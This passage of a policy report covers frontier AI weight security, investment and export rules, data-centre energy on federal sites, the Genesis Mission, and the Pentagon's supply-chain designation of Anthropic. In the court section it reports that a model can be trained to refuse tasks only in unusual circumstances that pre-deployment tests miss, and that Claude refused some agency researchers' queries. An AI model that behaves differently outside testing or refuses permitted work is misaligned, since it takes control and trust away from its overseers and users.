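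This is a good argument about the total risk from AI, since a thief can go to the least secure laboratory. It is weaker if one company is well ahead, because a rival state that wants the best model has to steal it from that company. The critical essay *AI companies aren't planning to secure* makes a similar complaint about Google DeepMind, whose framework recommends security levels from about SL2 to SL4, depending on a model's abilities. The essay points out that these are only recommendations.

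The timetable may also be too slow. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) aims to complete a "strong majority" of a long list of security improvements by July 2027. It also thinks its AI could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. The company could therefore have a much more valuable model to protect several months before it completes those security improvements.

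In May 2026 the company doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes to measure how much isolation would slow its researchers, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had put less effort into the physical security that should accompany those environments. As it began to build its own data centres, it added a goal for guarding them.

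Outsiders have verified little of this. METR found sections on securing weights in 11 company safety policies, but a policy only shows what a company intends. Anthropic publishes risk reports with some details removed. It says that since April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest, has been able to request outside reviews of these reports and must approve the reviewers. A reviewer can find errors in a report's reasoning, but a team that tries to steal the weights would provide better evidence of how secure they are. No frontier laboratory appears to have published an independent audit that rates its security on RAND's scale.

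*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's analysis, points out that, by Anthropic's own admission, some of its monitoring does not yet cover all employees or all use of sensitive computers. Such gaps matter because the case for releasing strong models depends on security. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all relied on the claim that extremists could not steal their weights.

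### Duties at nuclear plants, pathogen laboratories and AI laboratories

| Site | Security the law requires | Staff checks | Outside inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear power plant | Armed guards able to defeat a defined attack | Criminal record, psychological assessment, drug tests | Federal inspectors and mock attacks |
| US laboratory with listed pathogens | Registration and a security plan | FBI check, with more for the most dangerous agents | Federal inspectors |
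| AI laboratory in the US | No federal standard for weights | None specific to AI | No routine inspection |
| AI laboratory covered by the EU AI Act | "Adequate" cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure | None specified in the Act | The Commission can demand information and evaluate models |
| AI laboratory in the UK | No standard for weights | None specific to AI | No routine inspection |

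The Nuclear Regulatory Commission defines the attack that American nuclear plants must prepare for, including the attackers' weapons and possible help from an insider, but keeps the exact details secret. At least every three years, it tests each plant's guards with a mock attack, which a plant can fail even if it has passed a paper review.

American rules on pathogens became stricter after an insider came under suspicion. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist who worked on anthrax at an army laboratory, had sent the contaminated letters of 2001. He died before a trial, and a National Academies panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from. In 2012 the government created a top tier of agents, including anthrax. Laboratories that hold these agents must have at least three security barriers, assess whether staff are suitable and monitor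 them for warning signs.

California's SB 53 comes closest to a binding security duty on AI laboratories in the United States. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that covers how they secure unreleased weights, and the state can seek up to $1 million for a violation. However, each company chooses its own security level. Anthropic keeps a separate compliance framework for such laws, so the more ambitious promises in its Responsible Scaling Policy are not necessarily enforceable.

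In California, a theft of model weights counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or injury. Officials might therefore not learn that a foreign government had stolen a model and quietly used it. Anthropic's proposed federal framework (2026) would count the theft itself, which is the better definition. New York's RAISE Act will soon add its own duties.

Federal security help is voluntary for AI companies. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directed defence, energy and intelligence officials to form partnerships with "willing" companies by early October. Under these partnerships, officials may share threat intelligence, help vet staff, test defences and improve data-centre security. The White House accord of September 2026 is also voluntary. A laboratory that does classified work for the government has binding duties, but these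 protect the government's secrets rather than the company's own model weights.

The European duty applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk, and the Commission has been able to fine their developers since August 2026. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. Companies that sign it agree to report a theft of weights within five days and to guard against insiders and non-state outside attackers, a standard similar to SL3. Companies that refuse to sign must still meet the Act's vaguer standard. Britain has a voluntary code on AI cyber security, but its bill on data centres sets no standard for protecting a model.

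American lawmakers could start by copying the security tests used at nuclear sites rather than the armed guards. A law could require laboratories to report any theft of model weights and to let an independent team try to steal the weights each year, with the results going to the government in confidence. Officials would learn more from this than from another written framework, and they would not have to settle the experts' disagreement about SL4 first.

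### Investors and research partners

A foreign state may be able to obtain an AI company's secrets by buying a share in it. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies chaired by the Treasury, can review foreign takeovers and some smaller investments that bring a board seat or access to technical secrets, and the President can block a deal. CFIUS has less power over passive stakes. In 2024, for example, the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX sold the largest part of its non-voting Anthropic shares to a fund owned by Abu Dhabi.

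Investors must notify CFIUS before some deals involving technology that would need an export licence. When the Commerce Department removed its export-control category for closed model weights in November 2026, it also removed a possible trigger for notification. Notification may still be required if a laboratory holds other controlled technology, and CFIUS can open a review itself. Even so, officials who relax an export control should check how the change affects investment rules.

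Export controls cover many pathogens and some biotechnology equipment, and genetic data is protected separately. Official attitudes have hardened. CFIUS let the Chinese company BGI buy Complete Genomics, an American gene-sequencing firm, in 2012, but in 2019 it made a Chinese investor sell its majority stake in PatientsLikeMe, a website where patients share health data.

The White House wants to widen CFIUS's powers over critical technologies and to monitor some "greenfield" investments, in which a foreign company sets up a new operation instead of buying an existing one. Greenfield investments matter for AI because a foreign laboratory could open an office in San Francisco and hire its rivals' researchers without buying a company. The White House also plans to ease restrictions on investors who can show they are independent of adversaries.

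Under Treasury rules on outbound investment, in force since January 2025, Americans cannot make certain investments in Chinese companies that develop AI models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, or 10²⁴ if the training data is mainly biological sequences. They must report investments in companies whose models exceed 10²³ FLOP. DeepSeek's V3 falls between 10²³ and 10²⁵, so on compute alone an investment in DeepSeek would have to be reported but would not be prohibited. The rule has the same weakness as other compute thresholds, but it restricts the advice and contacts that often come with American investment. The lower threshold for biological data also covers some of the risk from biotechnology, which is not one of the programme's sectors.

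Research-security rules work through public grants. A January 2021 presidential memorandum required influential researchers with federal funding to disclose foreign jobs, money and other ties. The White House now plans to vet proposals automatically and to ban fundamental research funding for high-risk organisations, including companies on a Pentagon list of Chinese military firms. These rules affect university biologists much more than frontier AI laboratories, which can do without federal grants.

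Britain also uses visas to control who works on sensitive subjects at its universities. Many foreign postgraduates and researchers need security clearance first, although citizens of the United States, EU countries and some other allies are exempt.

### What Memorandum 25 asked of the intelligence agencies

President Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Memorandum 25), signed on 24 October 2024, treated spying on private AI companies as a government problem. It gave the National Security Council staff and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence 90 days to recommend changes to intelligence priorities that would help agencies spot foreign threats to American AI and chip companies.

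The October 2024 US National Security Memorandum on AI gave the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and other agencies 180 days to identify critical points in the AI supply chain and list the most plausible ways foreigners could disrupt or compromise them. The agencies then had to work continually to reduce those risks. The memorandum also told the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) to consider, where appropriate, whether a deal would give foreigners access to training techniques or other proprietary information about powerful AI.

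The first deadline under Memorandum 25 fell on 22 January 2025, two days after President Trump took office, and the second fell in April. NSPM-11 rescinded and replaced Memorandum 25 in June 2026. The new memorandum tells the Director of National Intelligence to prioritize studying foreign AI that threatens the United States. It offers companies security help but does not repeat the order to map weak points in the supply chain, though a classified annex may contain a similar order. CFIUS keeps the powers it has under other laws.

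NSPM-11 also drops the earlier statement that bringing skilled foreign AI workers to the United States is a national security priority. The White House's August 2026 strategy still promises to attract and keep "top-tier global talent", but in less specific terms.

### Data centres abroad

A laboratory that stores its model weights in a foreign data centre faces risks that better passwords can't remove. The host government can demand access under its own law, recruit local staff as informants or send in the police. RAND warns that weights are much harder to secure in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power for domestic operations. The host country's enemies may also attack the data centre, as Iran did with Amazon's in the United Arab Emirates.

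The law does little to fill the gap. A country that buys American reactor fuel has to promise to guard it, but a data centre that receives the weights of a closed American model no longer has to meet a security condition specific to those weights. The November 2026 rule on chips deals mainly with Chinese customers, and a data centre without any could still have poor physical security and corrupt staff.

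A laboratory doesn't always need to send its best weights abroad to serve customers there. A signal takes about 75 milliseconds to travel through 15,000 kilometres of optical fibre, roughly enough to reach the Gulf from the eastern United States. The round trip adds 150 milliseconds to each request, which most chatbot users would hardly notice. Companies build data centres abroad for other reasons, including power, capital and local rules that keep data in the country. They could run older models there for foreign customers and keep the strongest weights at home.

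If the strongest model has to run abroad, the laboratory can use confidential computing, in which chips keep the weights encrypted even during use. RAND's experts strongly supported this technique in 2024, although it wasn't ready for full use. The laboratory can also limit outgoing data and remain able to withdraw the encryption keys. None of these measures would protect the service from a missile strike, so customers would also need a backup elsewhere.

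### What secrecy costs

*Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on select agent research in the United States* (Dias et al., 2010) examined whether the pathogen rules had damaged science. It compared papers on anthrax and Ebola from before and after 2002, using *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium the rules did not cover, as a control.

The number of papers and authors grew, but each paper cost about two to five times as much in research funding. Authors also left the field at a higher rate, which did not happen with the control organism. Collaboration with foreign scientists grew in Ebola research but shrank in anthrax research that did not involve live, dangerous bacteria. Rules on a small group of hazards may therefore have discouraged related but harmless work.

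The cost estimate probably overstates the effect of the rules, because federal funding for biodefence rose sharply after the anthrax letters and some of it paid for buildings, vaccines and newcomers who had not yet published. The estimate is still a useful warning to university AI researchers, who might have to pay for guards and paperwork out of their grants. It is less relevant to a frontier laboratory, which can afford the paperwork and doesn't measure its success in published papers.

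*The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (2023), by the economist Daniel Gross, studies the secrecy orders that the US government imposed during the Second World War on more than 11,000 patent applications, in fields such as radar, electronics and synthetic materials. Inventors could not disclose the inventions or apply for patents abroad. The government lifted nearly all the orders when the war ended, so Gross could follow what happened to the inventions and the companies afterwards.

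The orders seem to have kept sensitive technology out of public view. They also slowed commercial use of the secret inventions and the development of later ones that might have built on them. Affected companies moved their patenting away from the restricted fields, and the shift lasted until at least 1960, long after the orders ended.

AI laboratories already keep many methods secret for commercial reasons, so a government order would add less secrecy than one did in 1942. Stopping researchers inside a company from talking to each other would do more harm, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider such separation central to protecting methods. At their two highest security levels, a laboratory might also need shielded rooms, government-style vetting and limits on researchers' travel.

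Reliance on foreign researchers makes it harder to restrict access to training methods than to model weights. The think tank MacroPolo found that in 2022, 38% of top-tier AI researchers at American institutions had taken their first degree in China, and 37% in the United States. American security clearances normally require citizenship. In a laboratory with 1,000 researchers, half of them foreign, a citizens-only rule for training methods would exclude 500 people from the core of their work. If only 30 people handled the weights directly, the same rule for weights would affect at most 30 people.

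Even for those 30 jobs, screening by nationality is a poor substitute for monitoring what people do. A citizens-only rule might have kept Ding from accessing Google's files, but it would not have stopped Ivins from working with anthrax, because he was a US citizen.

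## Supplying electricity, land and computing power

Strong security costs a laboratory money and slows its work, so officials who ask for it need to offer something in exchange. Frontier laboratories can usually raise capital but have more trouble getting permits, grid connections and sites for very large power stations. They also can't buy the data and equipment that national laboratories have built up over decades. In 2025 IFP proposed "Special Compute Zones", each with room for at least 5 gigawatts of AI computing, where the government would speed up permits and help finance power plants. In return, companies would have to guard their technology against foreign states. The Trump administration has since offered many of these benefits but required little of this security.

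### What the United States offers

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 treats electricity as a main obstacle, claiming that American energy capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China has rapidly built out its grid. The claim about American capacity is exaggerated, because the country's power stations have more than twice the capacity they had in 1975. But the country generated no more electricity in 2020 than in 2007, so utilities had little recent experience of fast growth.

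The plan would exempt routine data-centre work from full environmental review and open federal land to developers. It would bring more projects into FAST-41, a process in which federal agencies coordinate permits on a public timetable. Utilities would keep old power stations open longer and connect reliable new ones sooner, including nuclear and geothermal plants.

Under the plan, developers would have to keep equipment from foreign adversaries out of AI infrastructure, and defence officials would arrange priority access to computing power for a national emergency. The White House also promised security standards for data centres that serve the military and intelligence agencies. According to *Securing the Stack* (2026), a report by the think tank American Security Project, officials had not produced them by June 2026.

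President Trump had already signed four orders on nuclear energy in May 2025. One of them, Executive Order 14299, *Deploying Advanced Nuclear Reactor Technologies for National Security* (White House, 2025), required the Energy Secretary to start designating AI data centres as "critical defense facilities" if they are located at the department's sites or operated in coordination with them. The power plants and lines these centres need would count as "defense critical electric infrastructure". This status is narrower than that of a critical infrastructure sector. It matters most if the President declares a grid security emergency, because the Energy Secretary can then order utilities to protect the supply.

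The order also gave the Army three years to start running a reactor at a base, according to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Deploys Advanced Nuclear Reactor Technologies for National Security* (2025). It set a 30-month deadline, which falls in November 2027, for the first advanced reactor at an Energy Department site, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Nuclear Push to Power AI Data Centers*. Any reactor that developers can finish that quickly will probably be very small.

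### Data centres on old nuclear sites

The Department of Energy identified 16 possible sites for AI data centres in April 2025. In July it said it had chosen four to offer to developers first: Idaho, Oak Ridge, Paducah and Savannah River. The largest project so far is at a fifth site, Portsmouth, in southern Ohio.

| Site and former use | Planned data centre | Planned power | Status in late 2026 |
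|---|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth, Ohio: uranium enrichment | 10 GW | 10 GW, of which 9.2 GW is gas | State reviewing the first gas plant |
| Paducah, Kentucky: uranium enrichment | 1.8 GW | 2 GW of gas, up to 2.6 GW of batteries | Developers chosen, completion expected in 2031 |
| Savannah River, South Carolina: plutonium and tritium | 1 GW | About 2 GW, gas and later nuclear | Lease under negotiation since July |

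SB Energy, part of the Japanese group SoftBank, is the developer at Portsmouth. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* (2026) says that Japan will provide $33.3 billion for the gas plants under its trade agreement with the United States. In the same negotiations, the United States lowered its tariffs on Japanese goods, which a company borrowing money for a power station could not have offered.

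OpenAI will use the data centre at a 10 GW campus in Ohio, and Nvidia has secured the capacity for its equipment. According to Plant Services' *Nvidia secures AI compute capacity at data center campus in Ohio*, the first phase will start in 2028, with 4.25 GW of computing equipment at first and an option to expand to 8 GW. The campus's other 2 GW would probably go to cooling and losses.

Paducah relies more on private finance. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) puts the investment at more than $100 billion, all of it private. A spokesperson for the developer, Brookfield, told the Associated Press that about 30% would pay for construction and the rest for servers, chips and other equipment. Brookfield was still talking to possible customers, according to the Associated Press's *Energy Department to Turn Kentucky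 Uranium Plant into Data Center* (2026), so the investment depends on demand for the space.

### How many reactors Portsmouth would need

Suppose the Portsmouth campus draws its full 10 GW all the time. Each of the new Vogtle reactors in Georgia can produce about 1.1 GW, and a typical small modular reactor about 0.3 GW. American reactors deliver about 92% of their maximum output over a year because they stop for refuelling and repairs.

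10 ÷ (1.1 × 0.92) ≈ 9.9 large reactors

10 ÷ (0.3 × 0.92) ≈ 36.2 small reactors

The campus would therefore need ten large reactors or 37 small ones, plus a connection to the grid for the days when several stop at once. If the campus used 80% of its maximum power on average, eight large or 29 small reactors would be enough.

The Trump administration wants ten large reactors under construction nationwide by 2030, according to the Department of Energy's *Powering America's AI Future*. The first new Vogtle reactor took ten years from first concrete to commercial service. At that pace, a reactor started in 2030 would be ready in 2040, or in 2036 if builders took six years. OpenAI expects its first computers at Portsmouth in 2028. *OpenAI joins data center venture at former nuclear enrichment site* (Shillcock, 2026) describes a six-year construction plan, which would end around 2032.

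Small reactors may arrive sooner, but not in these numbers. TerraPower received a construction permit in March 2026 for a 345-megawatt reactor in Wyoming and hopes to finish it around 2030. The Energy Department is sharing the cost of early small reactors in Tennessee and Michigan, which their owners expect to be operating in the early 2030s. Restarting a closed plant is faster. The department has lent $1.52 billion for the Palisades plant in Michigan and $1 billion for Crane in Pennsylvania. However, the two plants would together supply only about 1.6 GW, and Microsoft has already agreed to buy Crane's output.

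Gas will therefore power Portsmouth for many years. Ohio regulators are considering a first plant of 1.7 GW, which could emit more than 9 million tons of greenhouse gases a year, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *Huge gas power plant and data center planned in southern Ohio* (2026). At the same rate, 9.2 GW would emit about 49 million tons a year. Actual emissions could be lower, because estimates for permits often assume that a plant runs almost constantly. Gas plants are cheaper to build than nuclear reactors. Two reactors at Vogtle cost more than $30 billion. At that price, ten would cost over $150 billion, more than four times the Japanese funding for the gas plants.

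The Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency describes the electricity supply for Savannah River as "natural gas bridging to nuclear energy" but gives no date for the switch (NNSA, 2026). A company that has paid for a gas plant has good reason to keep it running for decades. The switch is more likely if the lease sets a date for it.

Nuclear fuel is a further constraint. In January 2026 the Energy Department awarded $2.7 billion to three companies to expand uranium enrichment. One of them, Centrus, already enriches uranium at the Portsmouth site, and another, General Matter, plans to do so at Paducah. The two sites could supply fuel for new reactors while their data centres run on gas.

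### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission supplies researchers with computing power and data. President Trump created it on 24 November 2025 in Executive Order 14363, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025). The order calls for a research system that includes robotic laboratories where possible. A model could then design an enzyme, a robot could make and test it, and the results could improve the model's next design.

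The order lists biotechnology and nuclear fission and fusion among the priority fields, so AI serves as a research tool for the two technologies that governments classify with it.

In December 2025 the Department of Energy signed memorandums of understanding with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and xAI (*Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations*, 2025). The government has data and laboratories that these companies lack, but it needs their models and chips. By November 2026, companies had promised computing time, access to models and other help worth $2.5 billion, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*.

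In July 2026 the Energy Department chose 278 projects for the mission, involving 342 institutions. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofit organisations four. Selection does not guarantee funding, according to the department's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). The largest award, $60 million over three years, went to a nuclear project that aims to halve reactor development time and operating costs. Idaho National Laboratory leads the project, according to Nuclear News' *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects* (2026).

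In October the department awarded $159 million to 12 more projects. ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects* (2026) mentions tools for designing enzymes and a fivefold expansion of a database of RNA structures. In November the mission's director, Darío Gil, put the total at 297 projects.

Japan became the first foreign partner in June 2026. Japan and the United States each plan to spend $500 million over five years, if their legislatures provide the money. The Department of Energy's *United States and Japan Announce Historic $1 Billion Partnership* (2026) lists 11 joint teams, whose fields include fusion and biotechnology.

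The rest of the budget is less certain than the announcements suggest. Federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion, about a twentieth of the planned private investment at Paducah. But the White House asked for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office in the 2027 budget, and both chambers of Congress refused. A Senate draft would provide about $467.8 million for Genesis work across three of the department's offices. Gil told FedScoop that the mission's impact is limited by its funding.

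### British and European versions

The UK government announced AI Growth Zones in January 2025 and had named five by early 2026. The first was at Culham in Oxfordshire, where the UK Atomic Energy Authority has its headquarters. Applicants generally had to show how they could get at least 500 megawatts by 2030. The government offers help with planning and grid connections, and intends to cut electricity prices for data centres in some areas from April 2027.

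The discount is up to £24 per megawatt-hour in Scotland, where the grid often can't carry all the wind power to customers further south. At the full discount, a 500-megawatt data centre running constantly would save about £105 million a year. By comparison, the government promised £5 million per zone to help local people and businesses benefit from AI. If new demand in Scotland means paying fewer wind farms to switch off, the savings may cover part of the discount. The government also plans small nuclear reactors at Wylfa, near the North Wales zone, but doesn't expect power from them until the 2030s.

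The European Union puts more public money into the computers themselves. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for up to five AI "gigafactories", data centres with around 100,000 advanced chips each. Companies and governments responded with 76 expressions of interest. Under rules that EU governments approved in January 2026, the EU can pay up to 17% of the cost of the computing equipment if participating countries pay at least as much. Private investors provide the rest. European researchers and start-ups are supposed to get access to the gigafactories.

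The EU had not yet chosen the sites at that point. If each chip uses about 2 kilowatts, including cooling, a gigafactory would need 200 megawatts, one-fiftieth as much as the Portsmouth campus. The European plan gives governments more say over who uses the computers, but it would add much less computing power.

### Who pays, and who objects

Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimate that data centres could use 11.8% of American electricity by the end of the decade, which gives electricity customers reason to worry. The administration has responded with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, under which technology companies provide or buy new power supplies and pay for the grid upgrades they need. At Portsmouth, SB Energy has promised $4.2 billion for transmission lines.

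The pledge covers the direct costs better than the indirect ones. If they ran constantly, 9.2 GW of gas plants would burn roughly 1.5 billion cubic feet of gas a day, more than 1% of American production. That demand could raise heating bills for households that use gas, wherever they live.

In the 1950s, a group of private utilities built two coal power stations to supply the Portsmouth enrichment plant. The plant stopped enriching uranium in 2001, but the power stations kept running, and from 2020 a state law made electricity customers across Ohio cover some of the stations' losses. The legislature ended the charge in 2025. A data centre could leave customers with similar costs if demand for AI falls short of expectations.

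Binding rules protect customers better than a pledge. Since 2025, Ohio's utility regulator has required new large data centres served by the utility AEP Ohio to pay for at least 85% of the electricity they reserve, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. Customers still bear some risk, because power stations last much longer than 12 years.

Developers must also deal with objections from local residents, even on federal land. The Portsmouth project gained FAST-41 coverage in June 2026, but it still needs state permits and an agreement with Pike County. The county approved a non-binding outline on 18 November. Six days later, residents questioned it for more than three and a half hours, according to *Pike County Residents Pack Waverly Meeting Over Data Center Term Sheet* (Tackett, 2026), which relies on a local outlet's account. They raised concerns about contamination from the old plant,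 illness, water and noise.

Under the outline, the developer would pay no tax on the buildings. In exchange, it would pay up to $300 million upfront and up to $1.5 billion over time, according to the county's lawyer. The Energy Department points to Loudoun County in Virginia, where data centres brought in more than $875 million in tax in a single year. Jobs are a weaker argument, since Paducah expects 600 permanent ones, or one for every $167 million invested.

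Critics can also complain that the tax exemption makes the public subsidise rich companies. Supporters can reply that few other investors want a contaminated enrichment site, and that the companies pay for most of the construction. The complaint is stronger when the public gets little that the company wouldn't have provided anyway. A government that considers frontier AI strategic would most obviously ask for better security, but the Energy Department's announcements for Portsmouth and Paducah mention no standard for guarding model weights.

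The department could require theft reporting and independent security tests in its leases without waiting for Congress to require them of every laboratory. It has the most leverage before it signs, because a company that rejects the terms would lose the site and the federal help that comes with it, though it could still build on private land.

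## Choosing which laboratories the state supports, buys from or restricts

The White House's technology list covers fields, not companies. But an agency that wants to buy, test or restrict a frontier model has to deal with a particular firm, and only a handful of American firms train such models. These dealings can affect a laboratory far more than the list does. The Pentagon had used Anthropic's models since 2024, but in March 2026 it declared the company a risk to national security.

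### Contracts, tests and invitations

In mid-2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI up to $200 million each. How much each company earns depends on how much work the military orders. Soon afterwards the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for other agencies, obtained the same companies' models at nominal prices, such as $1. A laboratory makes no money at that price, but thousands of civil servants get used to its product.

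| Laboratory | Pentagon award, 2025 | Price to federal agencies, 2025 | Testing agreement with the Commerce Department, 2024 | Genesis Mission memorandum, 2025 | White House accord, 2026 | Restrictions in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | July, up to $200 million | $1 | August | Yes | Signed | Supply-chain risk designation in March, export licence in June |
| Google | July, up to $200 million | $0.47 | None | Yes | Signed | None known |
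| OpenAI | June, up to $200 million | $1 | August | Yes | Signed | Request in June to limit GPT-5.6 |
| xAI, now SpaceXAI | July, up to $200 million | $0.42 | None | Yes | Signed | None known |
| Meta | Not among the four | Free | None | No | Signed | None known |

Of these channels, only the Pentagon awards bring the laboratories much money. Through the testing agreements, officials got early access to new models and the laboratories learned early what worried the government. A company gives up little by accepting a White House invitation, and the invitation shows investors that the government favours the company.

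A company that already works with the government also finds it easier to get more work, because it has cleared staff and approved cloud services and can start on a secret project while a newcomer waits for vetting. Anthropic lost its place despite having these advantages.

### The dispute over Claude

Before the dispute, the Pentagon had checked Anthropic and found no supply-chain risk. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the company received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. From March 2025, the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's Claude models for national security work. Anthropic's terms allowed its use for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited its use for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous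 warfare.

These terms became a problem in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services, which left little room for an exception.

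Anthropic had two reasons: it thought Claude was too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could cause, and it thought AI had enabled forms of surveillance that existing law did not address. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The Pentagon saw the dispute as one over who decides. Hegseth said the department's other suppliers would never hold a veto over it. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and its negotiator, later said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had proposed in December that the Pentagon call the company in real time to ask for exceptions. If so, a commander might have had to phone a supplier during an operation, which few armed forces would accept.

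At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The threats are hard to reconcile, because the government would be treating Anthropic as a danger in one case and as essential in the other.

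Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments that depended on it. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

The legal paperwork came afterwards. Michael set out the case against Anthropic in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March, and Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to agreeing on a contract.

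OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement within hours of the break. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force. In a memo to Anthropic's staff that the press later obtained, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". He also wrote that the Pentagon disfavoured Anthropic partly because the company had not supported Trump.

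### Two laws and two verdicts

Hegseth relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that the newer law gives a company 60 days to petition the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit).

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A 2010 provision on defence purchasing | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
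| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
| Must the supplier intend harm? | Yes | No, according to the majority |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by 2 votes to 1, 25 September 2026 |
| Position in late November 2026 | Permanent injunction against the designation | Designation in force, request for rehearing pending |

Congress wrote the 2010 provision because it feared attacks through imported information technology, and it defined the risk as an "adversary" sabotaging or otherwise subverting a national security system. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found almost no sign of such a risk in the government's evidence. Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a war, but the company can't access a model after the Pentagon installs it, and can't see what users type. Cloud providers and the Pentagon also test each new model before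 it is used.

The government then conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Its remaining argument was that it could no longer trust Anthropic, based largely on what the company had said in the press. Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had acted without first giving the company a fair chance to respond. She also found that Hegseth had no authority to order military contractors to boycott Anthropic. She stressed that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

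The D.C. Circuit accepted the Pentagon's case under the 2018 law. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority relied on two pieces of evidence: Claude had turned down questions from researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had described a potential operation as a breach of its terms. The majority found it sufficient that the Pentagon reasonably feared a refusal during active operations, whatever Anthropic's motives. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the law also required malicious intent.

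The two courts disagreed less than the results suggest. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying it had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions and "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions". The majority read the 2018 law as depending on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

The evidence of refusals was thin. Lin described a similar incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and nothing in Lin's record showed that the agency was dissatisfied. For military operations, Michael's example in the California case was a comment that an unnamed Anthropic executive made to another supplier. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did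 not object to that use.

The majority still had a reasonable point about the technology, because a laboratory can make a model unreliable for soldiers even without a back door. Before delivery, it can train the model to refuse certain tasks. Tests before use will catch common refusals but may miss one that appears only in unusual circumstances.

Every frontier laboratory trains its models to refuse some requests. If the ability to do this is enough to justify excluding a supplier, the Pentagon could exclude any of these laboratories after a disagreement over terms. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* similarly argues that officials could use a law associated with hostile or compromised suppliers against American companies whose restrictions conflict with military needs. Congress could prevent this by requiring evidence that a supplier is less reliable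 than its competitors, or that it hid a restriction.

Anthropic told the California court that the designation and the other measures against it could cost it between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and cut its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even $2 billion is ten times the ceiling of the 2025 award. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against judicial interference in military purchasing during a war. Anthropic's estimate assumed that Hegseth's boycott would stand, but Lin has blocked it.

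In late November 2026, the Pentagon could still remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use Anthropic's products on Pentagon work. The D.C. Circuit's ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

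Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, argues that the full D.C. Circuit will probably take the case because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. That is a small sample, and Anthropic could still lose after a rehearing.

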